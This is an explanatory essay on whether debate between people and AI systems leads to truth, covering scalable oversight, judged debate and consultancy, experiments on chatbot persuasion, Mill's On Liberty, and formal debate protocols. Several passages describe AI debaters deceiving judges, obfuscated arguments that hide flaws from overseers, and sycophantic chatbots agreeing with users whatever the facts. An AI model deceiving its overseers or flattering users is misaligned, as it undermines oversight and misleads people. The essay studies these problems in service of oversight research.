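# Whether Debate Between Humans and AI Tends Toward Truth or Amplifies Error

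## What counts as debate between people and AI, and how its effect on truth is measured

Debate between people and AI systems includes any exchange in which at least one party is an AI system, the parties give reasons for conflicting answers, and someone may change their answer as a result. It can be a formal contest before a judge or an argument with a chatbot about physics. The question is whether such exchanges leave people with more or fewer true beliefs, and which features of the setting affect the result.

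The question matters most for the supervision of AI. Developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rating helps only if the rater can tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. That becomes harder as the systems take on work their supervisors could not do. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of how a weaker overseer can evaluate a stronger system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that the method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. One proposed method, dating from 2018, is debate, in which a second AI system is assigned to expose the first one's errors. Its success depends on whether people side more often with the true argument even when they cannot fully check the arguments they hear.

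### Four settings

In a **judged debate**, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, human or machine, picks one. The debaters keep the answers they started with, so the debate can correct only the judge's belief. If developers then train the debaters on the verdicts, their later behavior can change too.

When **a person argues directly with an AI system**, either could give way. In experiments, researchers usually instruct the AI system to hold its position, and it mostly does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for assigned answers to questions of physics, probability, logic and fact. They conceded in 4% of conversations, and in all but one of those the assigned answer was false. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot has no assigned side, and the danger is often that it agrees with its user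 whatever the facts.

In **group deliberation**, people and AI systems discuss a question before each gives a final answer. Any member may correct any other, and the group's verdict depends on how it combines the answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put one person in a chat room with two language models, but each model argued for an assigned statement, so only the person was free to change sides.

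**Public contestation** has no fixed participants or end point. Claims and replies accumulate on social media, in encyclopedias and in the press. These exchanges can correct the disputants, the many readers who never join in, and the public record, which editors can amend. A correction may come too late to reach everyone who saw the error.

### The formats and the terms

A judged debate is like two builders disagreeing in front of a homeowner about why a wall is damp. One blames a leaking pipe, the other blames condensation, each attacks the other's explanation, and the homeowner decides whom to believe. In a consultancy, a single builder argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the homeowner has to find the weak points by asking questions.

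Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Ordinary chatbots, however, are not instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this instruction makes consultancy too easy to beat, because a judge who hears both sides will naturally do better than one who hears only the wrong side half the time. Some experiments therefore use *open* consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal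 (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it as the cleaner baseline.

Truth advantage is the degree to which a true claim persuades more than a false one argued with equal skill and effort. Suppose one friend says the last bus leaves at eleven, which is true, and another says midnight. The first can point to the timetable, which the second has to explain away. If the two are equally eloquent and people still side with the first more often, truth has an advantage in that dispute. John Stuart Mill's defense of free discussion relies on something like this advantage. Equal skill is hard to arrange in an experiment. Jones and colleagues point out that the true answer is usually also the one a chatbot would give if nobody had assigned it a side, so it may argue better for the truth only because it is defending its default answer.

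Noise and bias are different kinds of error. If a hundred people guess the weight of a pumpkin, their guesses scatter on both sides of the true weight. This scatter is noise, and averaging removes most of it. If they instead weigh the pumpkin on a scale that reads 200 grams too high, the error is bias, and their average will be 200 grams too high no matter how many people weigh it.

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of them.

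### A model of correction and corruption

A small model makes it possible to compare all these settings. Let *a* be the share of people who hold the right answer before an exchange. The correction rate *c* is the share of those holding a wrong answer who move to the right one. The corruption rate *e* is the share of those holding the right answer who move to a wrong one. After one exchange,

accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

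The first term is the share of people who were right and stayed right, and the second is the share who were wrong and switched to the right answer. If the exchange repeats at the same rates, accuracy stops changing when equal numbers switch in each direction, that is, when *ae* = (1 − *a*)*c*. Solving for *a* gives a long-run accuracy of *c*/(*c* + *e*), which doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. Each round multiplies the gap between current and long-run accuracy by 1 − *c* − *e*.

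| *c* | *e* | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

With *c* = 0.30 and *e* = 0.10, a group that begins evenly split climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 and tends to 0.75. With both rates at 0.20, a group that begins at 0.80 falls to 0.68 and tends to 0.50, no better than coin-tossing. Nothing in this second case favors falsehood, since arguments on each side win over one opponent in five. But the group has four times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to mend, so it loses 16 people in every hundred and gains 4. Persuasion without a truth advantage harms a well-informed group. (It would help a badly informed one: a group starting at 0.20 would rise to 0.32.)

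Even when debate favors truth, the advantage may be too small to raise accuracy. An exchange raises accuracy only when *c*/*e* is larger than *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds that a member is already right. When 80% of members are right, corrections must be more than four times as likely as corruptions, and when 90% are right, more than nine times. In the last row of the table, *c* is three times *e*, and accuracy still falls.

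Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, arrived at the same equation by repeatedly asking language models to reconsider their own answers. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched measured accuracy across eight models and eight sets of questions. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. When they gave models a perfect verifier, no right answer was abandoned, so *e* was zero and accuracy rose toward 100%. An external check, meaning a test that settles a dispute without relying on anyone's judgment of the arguments, would have the same effect in a human debate.

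The model rests on three assumptions, and people strain all of them.

- **Fixed rates.** The language models in these tests saw only their previous answer at each round, so every round was alike. People remember, and they differ in how firmly they hold a view. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a chatbot talked people out of a right answer 82% of the time when they were 50% confident in it, but 60% of the time at 90% confidence. For wrong answers the drop was much smaller, from 83% to 77%. Those who are still right after several rounds are probably the hardest to move, so real corruption should slow down.
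- **Two answers.** With only two on offer, whoever abandons an error lands on the truth. With five, a person can swap one error for another, and *c* depends on which error they began with.
- **Independent people.** Members of a group watch each other. If they drift toward whatever most of the others think, *c* and *e* shift with the state of the group, and the long-run formula no longer holds.

The two rates also reflect the whole setting, including who supplies the arguments, and not just how strongly the truth persuades a listener. If people believe everything an adviser tells them, and the adviser is right nine times in ten, then *c* is 0.90, *e* is 0.10, and accuracy reaches 0.90 in one step, even though these people would have believed a lie just as readily.

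### Why the measures disagree

Studies of debate mostly report one of three things: how far beliefs moved on average, how many people ended up right, or how well confidence matched correctness. The same discussion can be a success on one measure and a failure on another. For example, three people might be asked how probable a true claim is and answer 95%, 45% and 45%, so that only one leans the right way. After a discussion they answer 60%, 55% and 55%, and all three lean the right way. Accuracy has improved, but average belief in the truth has fallen from about 62% to 57%. Calibration has also got worse, because everyone is now right but their average confidence is only 57%.

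The opposite pattern appears in real data. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot argued against each participant's answer to one last question. Beliefs moved an average of 33 points toward the chatbot's side, a huge effect by the standards of persuasion research, but accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The chatbot won over 76% of participants when its answer was true and 82% when it was false, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the chatbot always disagreed with the participant, these two figures are *c* and *e*. Confidence rose from 21 to 76, on a scale where zero means entirely unsure. The conversations therefore changed beliefs substantially without improving accuracy, and they made calibration worse.

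An average can also hide differences in how many people change their beliefs by a large amount. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a language model argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, so the averages show no advantage for truth. But 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

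Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it combines corrections of wrong answers with losses of right ones. Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known technology, before and after a debate or a consultancy. Their percentages imply that 19 of the 54 people who were wrong before reading a debate corrected themselves, and 4 of the 38 who were right gave up the right answer. The correction rate *c* was therefore about 0.35 and the corruption rate *e* about 0.11. In the consultancy, which had a lone adviser, 16 of 39 corrected themselves and 18 of 41 went wrong, so *c* was about 0.41 and *e* about 0.44. These samples are small, and the difference between the two correction rates means little. The difference in corruption is much larger, with people abandoning right answers about four times as often after a consultancy as after a debate. Confidence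 in the consultancy group also rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy slipped from 51% to 49%.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar split on claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Their transition figures imply nearly equal correction rates (0.43 for debate, 0.42 for consultancy) but very different corruption rates (0.13 and 0.36), so almost all of debate's benefit came from protecting answers that were already right. They also reported Brier scores of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. A Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges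 did.

A judge's accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a judge who believes whatever answer an AI system chooses to give. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would score above 90% without checking anything. They propose comparing how strongly the judge believes the system when it argues for the truth with how strongly the judge believes it when it argues for a falsehood. If the judge gives the system's answer a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the trusting judge the difference is zero, because the system would do as well by lying as by telling the truth. The researchers concede that the measure relies on present-day models that lie because an experimenter told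 them to, and that a system with its own reasons to deceive might do it better.

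## Mill's case for free discussion and the conditions it sets

Mill set out the best-known argument that open disagreement corrects error in *On Liberty* (1859). He was writing against the silencing of opinions by law or social pressure, and he had whole societies and long stretches of history in mind. But his argument rests on claims about how people give up false beliefs, and those claims apply just as well to someone arguing with a chatbot.

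### What people lose by silencing an opinion

Mill considers separately what people lose when they silence an opinion that is true, one that is partly true, and one that is false.

If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to exchange an error for the truth. Those who want to silence it are usually sure that it is false, but they could be mistaken, and Mill says they are assuming their own infallibility. By this he means deciding the question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not merely feeling certain. His most striking example is Marcus Aurelius, a just and learned Roman emperor who persecuted Christianity because he sincerely believed it would damage society.

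Mill argues that presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to stop anyone from trying. This is his answer to the objection that governments must act on fallible judgment when they levy taxes or go to war, so they may also suppress opinions they judge dangerous. A town can reasonably send trucks over a bridge if inspectors have repeatedly looked for faults and found none, but if the town has banned inspections, the lack of reported faults is no evidence that the bridge is safe.

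On moral and political questions, Mill thinks opposing opinions usually each hold part of the truth. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilization without reserve, and Rousseau attacked it. Mill judged that they were nearer the truth overall, but that Rousseau recognized truths they were missing, such as the worth of a simple life. An opponent can therefore be mostly wrong and still correct the other side. The best answer may be one that neither side started with, so a model with only two answers leaves it out, and a judge who has to pick one of two debaters cannot choose it.

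Mill argues that even a wholly false opinion is worth hearing, because a true belief that nobody contests becomes "dead dogma, not a living truth". The people who hold it forget the reasons for it, and often its meaning too. He adds that such a belief is apt to give way before the flimsiest argument, which implies that people who hold a true belief out of habit will often be argued out of it, however confident they are.

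Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where "all the argument is on one side" and a student who learns the proof has learned the grounds. He thinks a rival explanation is possible in every other subject. Astronomers had to show why the sun doesn't go around the earth, and chemists had to show why burning things don't give off phlogiston, a substance many of them once believed in. He estimates that in morals and politics, three-quarters of the case for any view consists of explaining away whatever seems to favor a different one.

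### How people correct mistakes, and why truth can still lose

Mill says that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging it, and the hundredth is only somewhat better. Yet he thinks sensible opinions are, on the whole, more common than foolish ones. He attributes this to people's ability to correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience," and says that experience alone is not enough.

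Experience alone is not enough, because few facts are clear without interpretation. Suppose someone takes a herbal remedy for a cold and feels better within a week. The remedy seems to have worked, until a friend points out that most colds clear up in about a week anyway. Discussion also needs experience, since the two friends can't settle their disagreement unless someone finds out how long untreated colds last. Mill sees a similar weakness in the formal disputations of medieval universities. They trained students to understand both sides of a question, but they took their premises from authority and so could never expose errors in them.

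Mill calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thinks people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough legal or social punishment will usually stop either from spreading. Truth's advantage, in his view, is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears in a period tolerant enough for it to take hold.

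An idea that is usually suppressed can still survive if people keep rediscovering it. If authorities crush a new idea nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it survives at least one of twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the same calculation applies to false ideas, and people reinvent plenty of those too. Rediscovery favors truth only if false ideas fare worse under free criticism, because people keep finding evidence against them. Mill asserts that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", but he gives little evidence for this.

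Mill also doesn't say how long truth will take to prevail. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, points out that Mill knew false beliefs could prevail through any given period of free discussion. Macleod adds that Mill moves between claiming that people cannot have knowledge without free discussion and claiming that free discussion tends to produce it. The difference matters here because debate could be indispensable to knowledge and still leave most participants worse informed. Mill's claim is about the course of ages, so it can't be refuted by a ten-minute experiment or cited as a reason to expect truth to win in one.

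### Partisans and bystanders

Mill admits that free discussion often makes factions more hostile. Partisans reject a truth all the more violently because an opponent said it. He says the benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", who hears both sides and has no stake in either.

In *Self-Persuasion*, published in the *American Economic Review*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organizers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe the side they had to defend, and an hour of hearing the other side didn't reverse this.

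Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. In each round, the organizers announced a motion, such as breaking up technology companies that own both a platform and the products on it. Teams learned which side they were on, prepared for 15 minutes, and debated for about an hour. Because sides were random, any systematic difference in belief between them must come from having a side to argue. The researchers measured beliefs at the start of the competition, after the preparation, and after the debate. They asked debaters to estimate the probability of factual statements that would each help one side if true. They also asked how likely teams arguing for the motion were to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured debaters' confidence in the case rather than in their own skill.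 Accurate answers raised the chance of a cash prize, so debaters had a reason to answer honestly.

At the start, the two sides' factual beliefs were practically identical. After 15 minutes of preparation they were about 7 percentage points apart.

| Gap in percentage points | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs, between assigned sides | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case, between assigned sides (online only) | 6.9 | 7.9 |
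| Factual beliefs, by whether a debater's politics matched the motion | 4.6 | 1.4 |

The debaters stayed about as biased as before, since neither gap between the assigned sides changed by a statistically significant amount. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller narrowing. The debaters had evidently listened and learned more of the other side's case, because the number of opposing arguments they said they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

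The political gap, by contrast, mostly closed after the debate. Debaters whose politics matched the motion had begun more inclined to believe facts that supported it. When a separate group of debaters classified the motions as left- or right-wing, the gap was smaller, but Schwardmann and colleagues found that it fell in the same way, from 2.4 points to 0.2. Many of these people had just spent an hour arguing against their own politics. The researchers suggest that a disagreement persists when the debate keeps giving people a reason to defend it. If so, hearing the other side can shrink a bias as long as the person isn't defending that bias at the time, which is close to what Mill said about partisans.

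Experience only partly protected debaters from bias. Those with more than the median years of debating showed a factual gap of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but their confidence was just as biased. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. A factual gap of about 4 points remained on the second day of the online competitions.

The study offers less evidence about bystanders. The neutral adjudicators at the online competitions answered the same factual questions, and their average belief fell between those of the two sides. Schwardmann and colleagues report that the adjudicators' answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the prize, against about 65% for the debaters. Under the payment rule, the chance of winning is one minus the Brier score, so the adjudicators scored about 0.31 and the debaters about 0.35. Both groups would have done better by answering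 "50%" to everything. Having no side helped a little, but it didn't make the adjudicators well informed. They also answered before the debate began, so their scores can't show whether bystanders learn from listening. Experiments that put human judges in the bystander's position, watching AI systems argue, test that more directly.

These people were trying to win a contest, and the organizers had chosen motions with good arguments on both sides. People trying to reach agreement, or arguing about a question with one right answer, might behave differently. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who argued with chatbots readily conceded, so arguing for a view doesn't always make people hold it more firmly. But most people have little stake in a physics puzzle, and someone defending a political view against a chatbot is probably more like Mill's partisan.

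### A right to speak, a route to knowledge, or a market

Whether evidence like this matters to Mill's argument depends on what he was arguing for. He often writes as if he were defending a right. He calls the power to silence opinions illegitimate, and says all mankind would be no more justified in silencing one dissenter than the dissenter would be in silencing mankind.

Macleod reads the chapter as appealing to the value of knowledge and asking which rules of discussion serve it. On this reading, Mill doesn't claim an abstract right to air one's opinions or that speech is harmless. Macleod observes that an argument from knowledge alone can't show that discussion should be free whatever the cost. Experiments on human beings might also produce knowledge, but that doesn't settle whether to allow them. Mill therefore explains how discussion should work if people want it to lead to truth, and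 leaves open how much truth counts against privacy or security. Macleod also argues that "discussion" here means stating and considering claims that can be true or false, so burning a flag in protest would need a different defense.

The main objection to this reading is that it separates the chapter from the rest of the book, whose central principle is that society may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, describes Dale Miller's rival interpretation, in which the defense of discussion follows from that principle because discussion rarely risks harming others without their consent. Turner notes that Mill accepted several restrictions elsewhere, including penalties for private libel and for inciting a mob outside a corn dealer's house. He concludes that Mill's case is contingent. Turner writes that it would have been an important finding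 for Mill if free discussion turned out to hinder people from learning from each other.

The argument from knowledge is the part of Mill's case that experiments can strengthen or weaken, since a right to speak would hold even if debate were found to mislead people. In this argument, listeners benefit from speech, so an AI system's objections could be worth hearing even if the system has no rights. Mill says the peculiar evil of silencing an opinion is that it robs the human race, and those who disagree with the opinion even more than those who hold it.

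Mill didn't use the phrase "marketplace of ideas", though people often sum up his argument that way. The image comes from American law. In 1919 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in *Abrams v. United States*, wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power to get itself accepted in the competition of the market, and later judges supplied the phrase. Holmes's test treats acceptance as evidence of truth, but Mill thought majorities usually hold half-truths, often exaggerated ones. He also wanted people to keep hearing opinions they were inclined to reject, whereas a market lets unpopular products disappear. On open political questions, he said, whichever side is in the minority deserves encouragement as well as toleration.

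Customers may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Such a chatbot could succeed in the market while depriving its users of the opposition that Mill thought they needed. If competition for acceptance were enough, the fact that millions of people freely chose and enjoyed it would be a sign of health.

### Whether digital technology has overtaken the argument

Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, asks whether the argument still holds now that people form opinions online. He lists several changes that strain Mill's assumptions about how people exchange views. Speakers compete for attention at a faster pace, which tempts them to exaggerate. Platforms choose what to show by how many clicks it will attract, with little regard for accuracy or expertise. Audiences find it easier to shut out challenges to their beliefs. Someone who can't answer an opponent can drown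 them out instead, a tactic Blasi calls flooding. Anonymous accounts and bots mislead people about what the public thinks, and organized harassment silences some speakers.

Blasi still concludes that the argument survives. Disinformation and harassment, he says, fall outside what Mill meant by thought and discussion, so Mill's protection never covered them. Flooding is harder to deal with, because people can flood a debate with sincere opinions. Blasi thinks the only effective remedy consistent with Mill is for audiences to resist being swayed by sheer quantity. He also sees some offsetting gains, since new voices can find an audience and anyone can look things up. Mill, he points out, had few illusions about his own time. In 1836 Mill complained that the public read too much and too quickly, and that influence went to whoever spoke most often instead of most wisely. He published *On Liberty*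 23 years later all the same. Blasi thinks the ideal of the open mind matters most when it is hardest to achieve.

This is a good defense of the ideal, but it leaves open whether people still correct their errors. Someone can agree that open minds are the key to progress and still find that the corruption rate on a given platform is higher than the correction rate. Language models also make flooding much easier, because producing one more version of an argument takes almost no effort. Mill's bystander has to hear each side argued well enough to deserve attention, which is less likely when one side is fluently restated a thousand times, even if every restatement is honest.

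### What Mill's conditions ask of an AI system

Mill never lists conditions, but his argument depends on at least four: advocates who believe what they argue, listeners who can change their minds, time, and access to experience.

Mill says it isn't enough to hear the other side's arguments from your own teachers. You have to hear them from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost for them. A language model told to defend an assigned answer doesn't meet this condition in any ordinary sense. But Mill wants believers because they present a case in its most persuasive form, and where none exist he is willing to imagine them and supply them with the best arguments "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". An AI system that argued every side equally well could fill that role, but it is doubtful that current systems do. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can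 Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, cite documented political and moral biases in language models and warn that the opposing views they generate may come from a narrow range. An unpopular position could then get a weak defense, and the user would have no way of knowing that a real believer would have done better.

Mill also expects advocates to state their opponents' views honestly and to withhold nothing that favors their opponents. An AI system rewarded for winning debates has a reason to misrepresent opposing views and omit whatever supports them.

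AI systems can fail as listeners in two ways. Chatbots instructed to hold a position rarely concede, as Jones and colleagues found, but ordinary chatbots often give in too easily. Designers face a dilemma, according to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, because a system that never concedes may turn the conversation into a contest, while one that concedes too readily gives the user no real challenge. An open mind in Mill's sense yields to good reasons but not to bad ones. A test called MillStone measures how far language models shift when they read opposing arguments. AI may help the human listener more. Mill thought that social stigma silenced more opinions in England than the law did, and people appear to be less afraid of being judged by a chatbot than by another person.

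Chatbots give debate more time, since they will go through the same objection as often as anyone likes. But Mill's long-run hope depends on many people independently rediscovering a neglected truth. If millions of people take their arguments from the same few models, and those models share a blind spot, there will be fewer independent chances to find what the models miss.

A language model's access to experience comes largely from what people have written. Some systems can also search for new evidence or run calculations, which helps them check factual and mathematical claims. This helps less with the truths that Mill said people fully understand only after living through them, usually painfully.

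### Designing disagreement

Mill worried that as free discussion settled more questions, people would lose the opponents who made them defend and understand their beliefs. He wanted teachers to have "some contrivance" that would press the difficulties of a question on a learner as "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" would. He thought Plato's dialogues had once done this, but nothing in modern education did.

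CONSIDER, a prototype built by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues at the University of Oxford, is an attempt at such a contrivance. It deals with moral disagreements that people increasingly avoid discussing, such as those over abortion or immigration. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete. The user then answers a language model's questions about what they believe, why, and how strongly, and confirms or amends the model's summary. A separate model uses that summary to draw up an opposing set of values, including non-negotiable commitments. Another model argues with the user from that position to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values come first. At the end, further models analyze the conversation and show the user where the views converged, where they didn't, and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

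The researchers fix the opposing position before the argument starts because they expect the model would otherwise drift toward the user's wording and assumptions, until it was arguing for little more than the negation of the user's view.

CONSIDER's designers want users to understand their own values better, not to change their minds. This goal corresponds to Mill's point about dead dogma. The designers criticize tools that count any move toward the middle as a success, since someone who shifts from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, grown tired, or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative. The criticism is fair, but it makes their own goal hard to measure, because there is no agreed right answer from which to calculate a correction rate.

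Sixteen experts tried the prototype at a seminar in February 2026, from which its designers drew up a list of risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, or might gradually adopt the machine's description of their values as their own. Opposition might harden their views. The prototype can't look anything up, so it may let false claims pass. It shows that people can turn Mill's argument into working software, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues haven't yet tested whether it clarifies anyone's values, as Mill hoped discussion would.

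*AI doesn't seek truth, people do*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which helped fund that research, argues more broadly that supplying an answer, even a correct one, doesn't make a system truth-seeking. According to the essay, it is people who seek truth, by testing their convictions against other people's. Developers can build AI as an oracle whose answers nobody questions, or as a way to bring disagreements into the open and help people work through them. The essay favors the second approach and offers an imperfect example in Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users with different viewpoints rate the correction helpful.

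The essay is more optimistic than Mill. It holds that false beliefs tend to collapse given enough time, though some last for centuries, and it cites Newton's mechanics and the germ theory of disease as truths that survived attack. Those examples are known successes, and no one could cite a truth that its opponents had suppressed for good, which is why Mill looked at the movements that persecution had crushed. The Cosmos Institute concedes that false claims can now circulate openly while recommendation algorithms shield them from effective rebuttal. That weakens its answer to people who worry about misinformation, since the answer depends on rebuttals reaching the people who saw the claim.

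The warning about oracles is strongest for moral and political questions, where an answer without the opposing case gives people little idea of why they should believe it. It is weaker where an external check exists. If an AI system produces a mathematical proof and a computer verifies it, people can rely on the result without debating it. They would still have to study the proof to understand why the result is true, but Mill himself thought this was enough in mathematics.

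## Theory of judged debate: when the honest side should win

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a contest in which truth should prevail within a single exchange, rather than over the course of ages as Mill expected. One AI system gives an answer and a second criticizes it. The criticisms might be flawed too, so the first system replies, and the exchange continues until a person can tell who is right.

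Both systems receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train each system to win as often as it can. After training, the system can answer questions without debating. Neither debater has to lie, because they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. However, experimenters usually assign one side to lie so that they can see whether the honest side wins.

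The proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. The premise is demanding because an honest debater has to beat the best liar that training can produce.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures. If Alice had a better objection to Bali, she would have used it, so one line of argument is evidence about all the lines the debaters left out. This reasoning works only if Alice is good at debating, because a weak debater may miss a better objection.

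The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing six pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. After a debate it chose the right digit 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% if the dishonest program didn't have to name its digit in advance. Making that program commit helps the honest one, which then has only one wrong answer to refute. Neither program could lie about a pixel, but debaters who use words can misstate the evidence.

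### What a limited judge can decide

In the main theoretical result, a computer program takes the place of the human judge. The program runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

With one unopposed adviser, this judge can decide the questions in a class called NP, where a "yes" answer always has a proof the judge can check, just as a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. If two debaters oppose each other, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

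In a board game with a limited number of moves, an adviser can tell the judge that a certain opening move wins, but can't list every possible reply to prove it. In a debate, an opponent can play the best reply. The two then play out the game, and the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

The proof uses the same idea. With a lone adviser, the question is whether some statement makes the judge accept. With a debate, it is whether Alice can make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, with the judge accepting at the end. An older theorem shows that every PSPACE question can take this alternating form. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning response to anything Bob does, and if it is no, Bob has one to anything Alice does. In the model of correction and corruption, perfect play gives the judge a correction rate of 1 and a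 corruption rate of 0. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Finding one wrong number

Suppose a ledger contains 1,024 numbers that add up to 51,200, and Alice says the total is 51,207. The judge has time to read only one entry and do a few additions. Alice must state a total for each half of the ledger, and her two figures must add up to 51,207. The true figures add up to 51,200, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, and Alice must split it the same way. The disputed part shrinks to 512 numbers, then 256, and after ten splits to a single entry. Alice might say the entry is 57 when it is 50. The judge looks it up and Bob wins.

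Alice can move her error of 7 from one half to the other, or divide it between them, but she can't get rid of it. If she had told the truth, Bob would have lost whichever halves he picked. The judge checks ten additions and one entry, instead of doing 1,023 additions. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the prime numbers below an enormous limit.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge needs to read. In their method, called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. If the calculation has *s* steps, each combining two binary digits (bits), the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to see that step's two inputs and Alice's result. A calculation with a trillion steps would require about 43 bits. They prove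 that for PSPACE questions the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

The researchers' figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input is the minimum for an answer that depends on every bit of the input, and by their own formula a long calculation may take more. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since one disputed step in a medical argument could take an hour to understand. The debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power, and the researchers leave open whether the savings hold for real debaters, whose computing power is limited.

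### Obfuscated arguments

Bob has to know which half of the ledger is wrong. He can find out by adding up the numbers, but in a harder dispute he might have to guess. If Alice keeps her whole error in one half at every split and Bob guesses each time, his chance of reaching the entry that contains the error is one in 1,024.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a flaw that neither side could locate. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

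*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is itself prime. She divides its possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Bob therefore knows that Alice is wrong, but to identify which of her claims about the ranges is false, he would have to find a factor, and no known method does that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

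In this example, Bob could show the judge the quick test if the rules let him make his own case instead of only attacking Alice's. But often there is no such test, and the judge has no good rule to follow. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw rewards obfuscation, while one who rejects every argument too long to check in full throws out many correct ones.

### Protocols for debaters with limited power

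One approach is to make a debater write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge, so that the other debater can go through them and find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that the honest side can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that does exponentially more.

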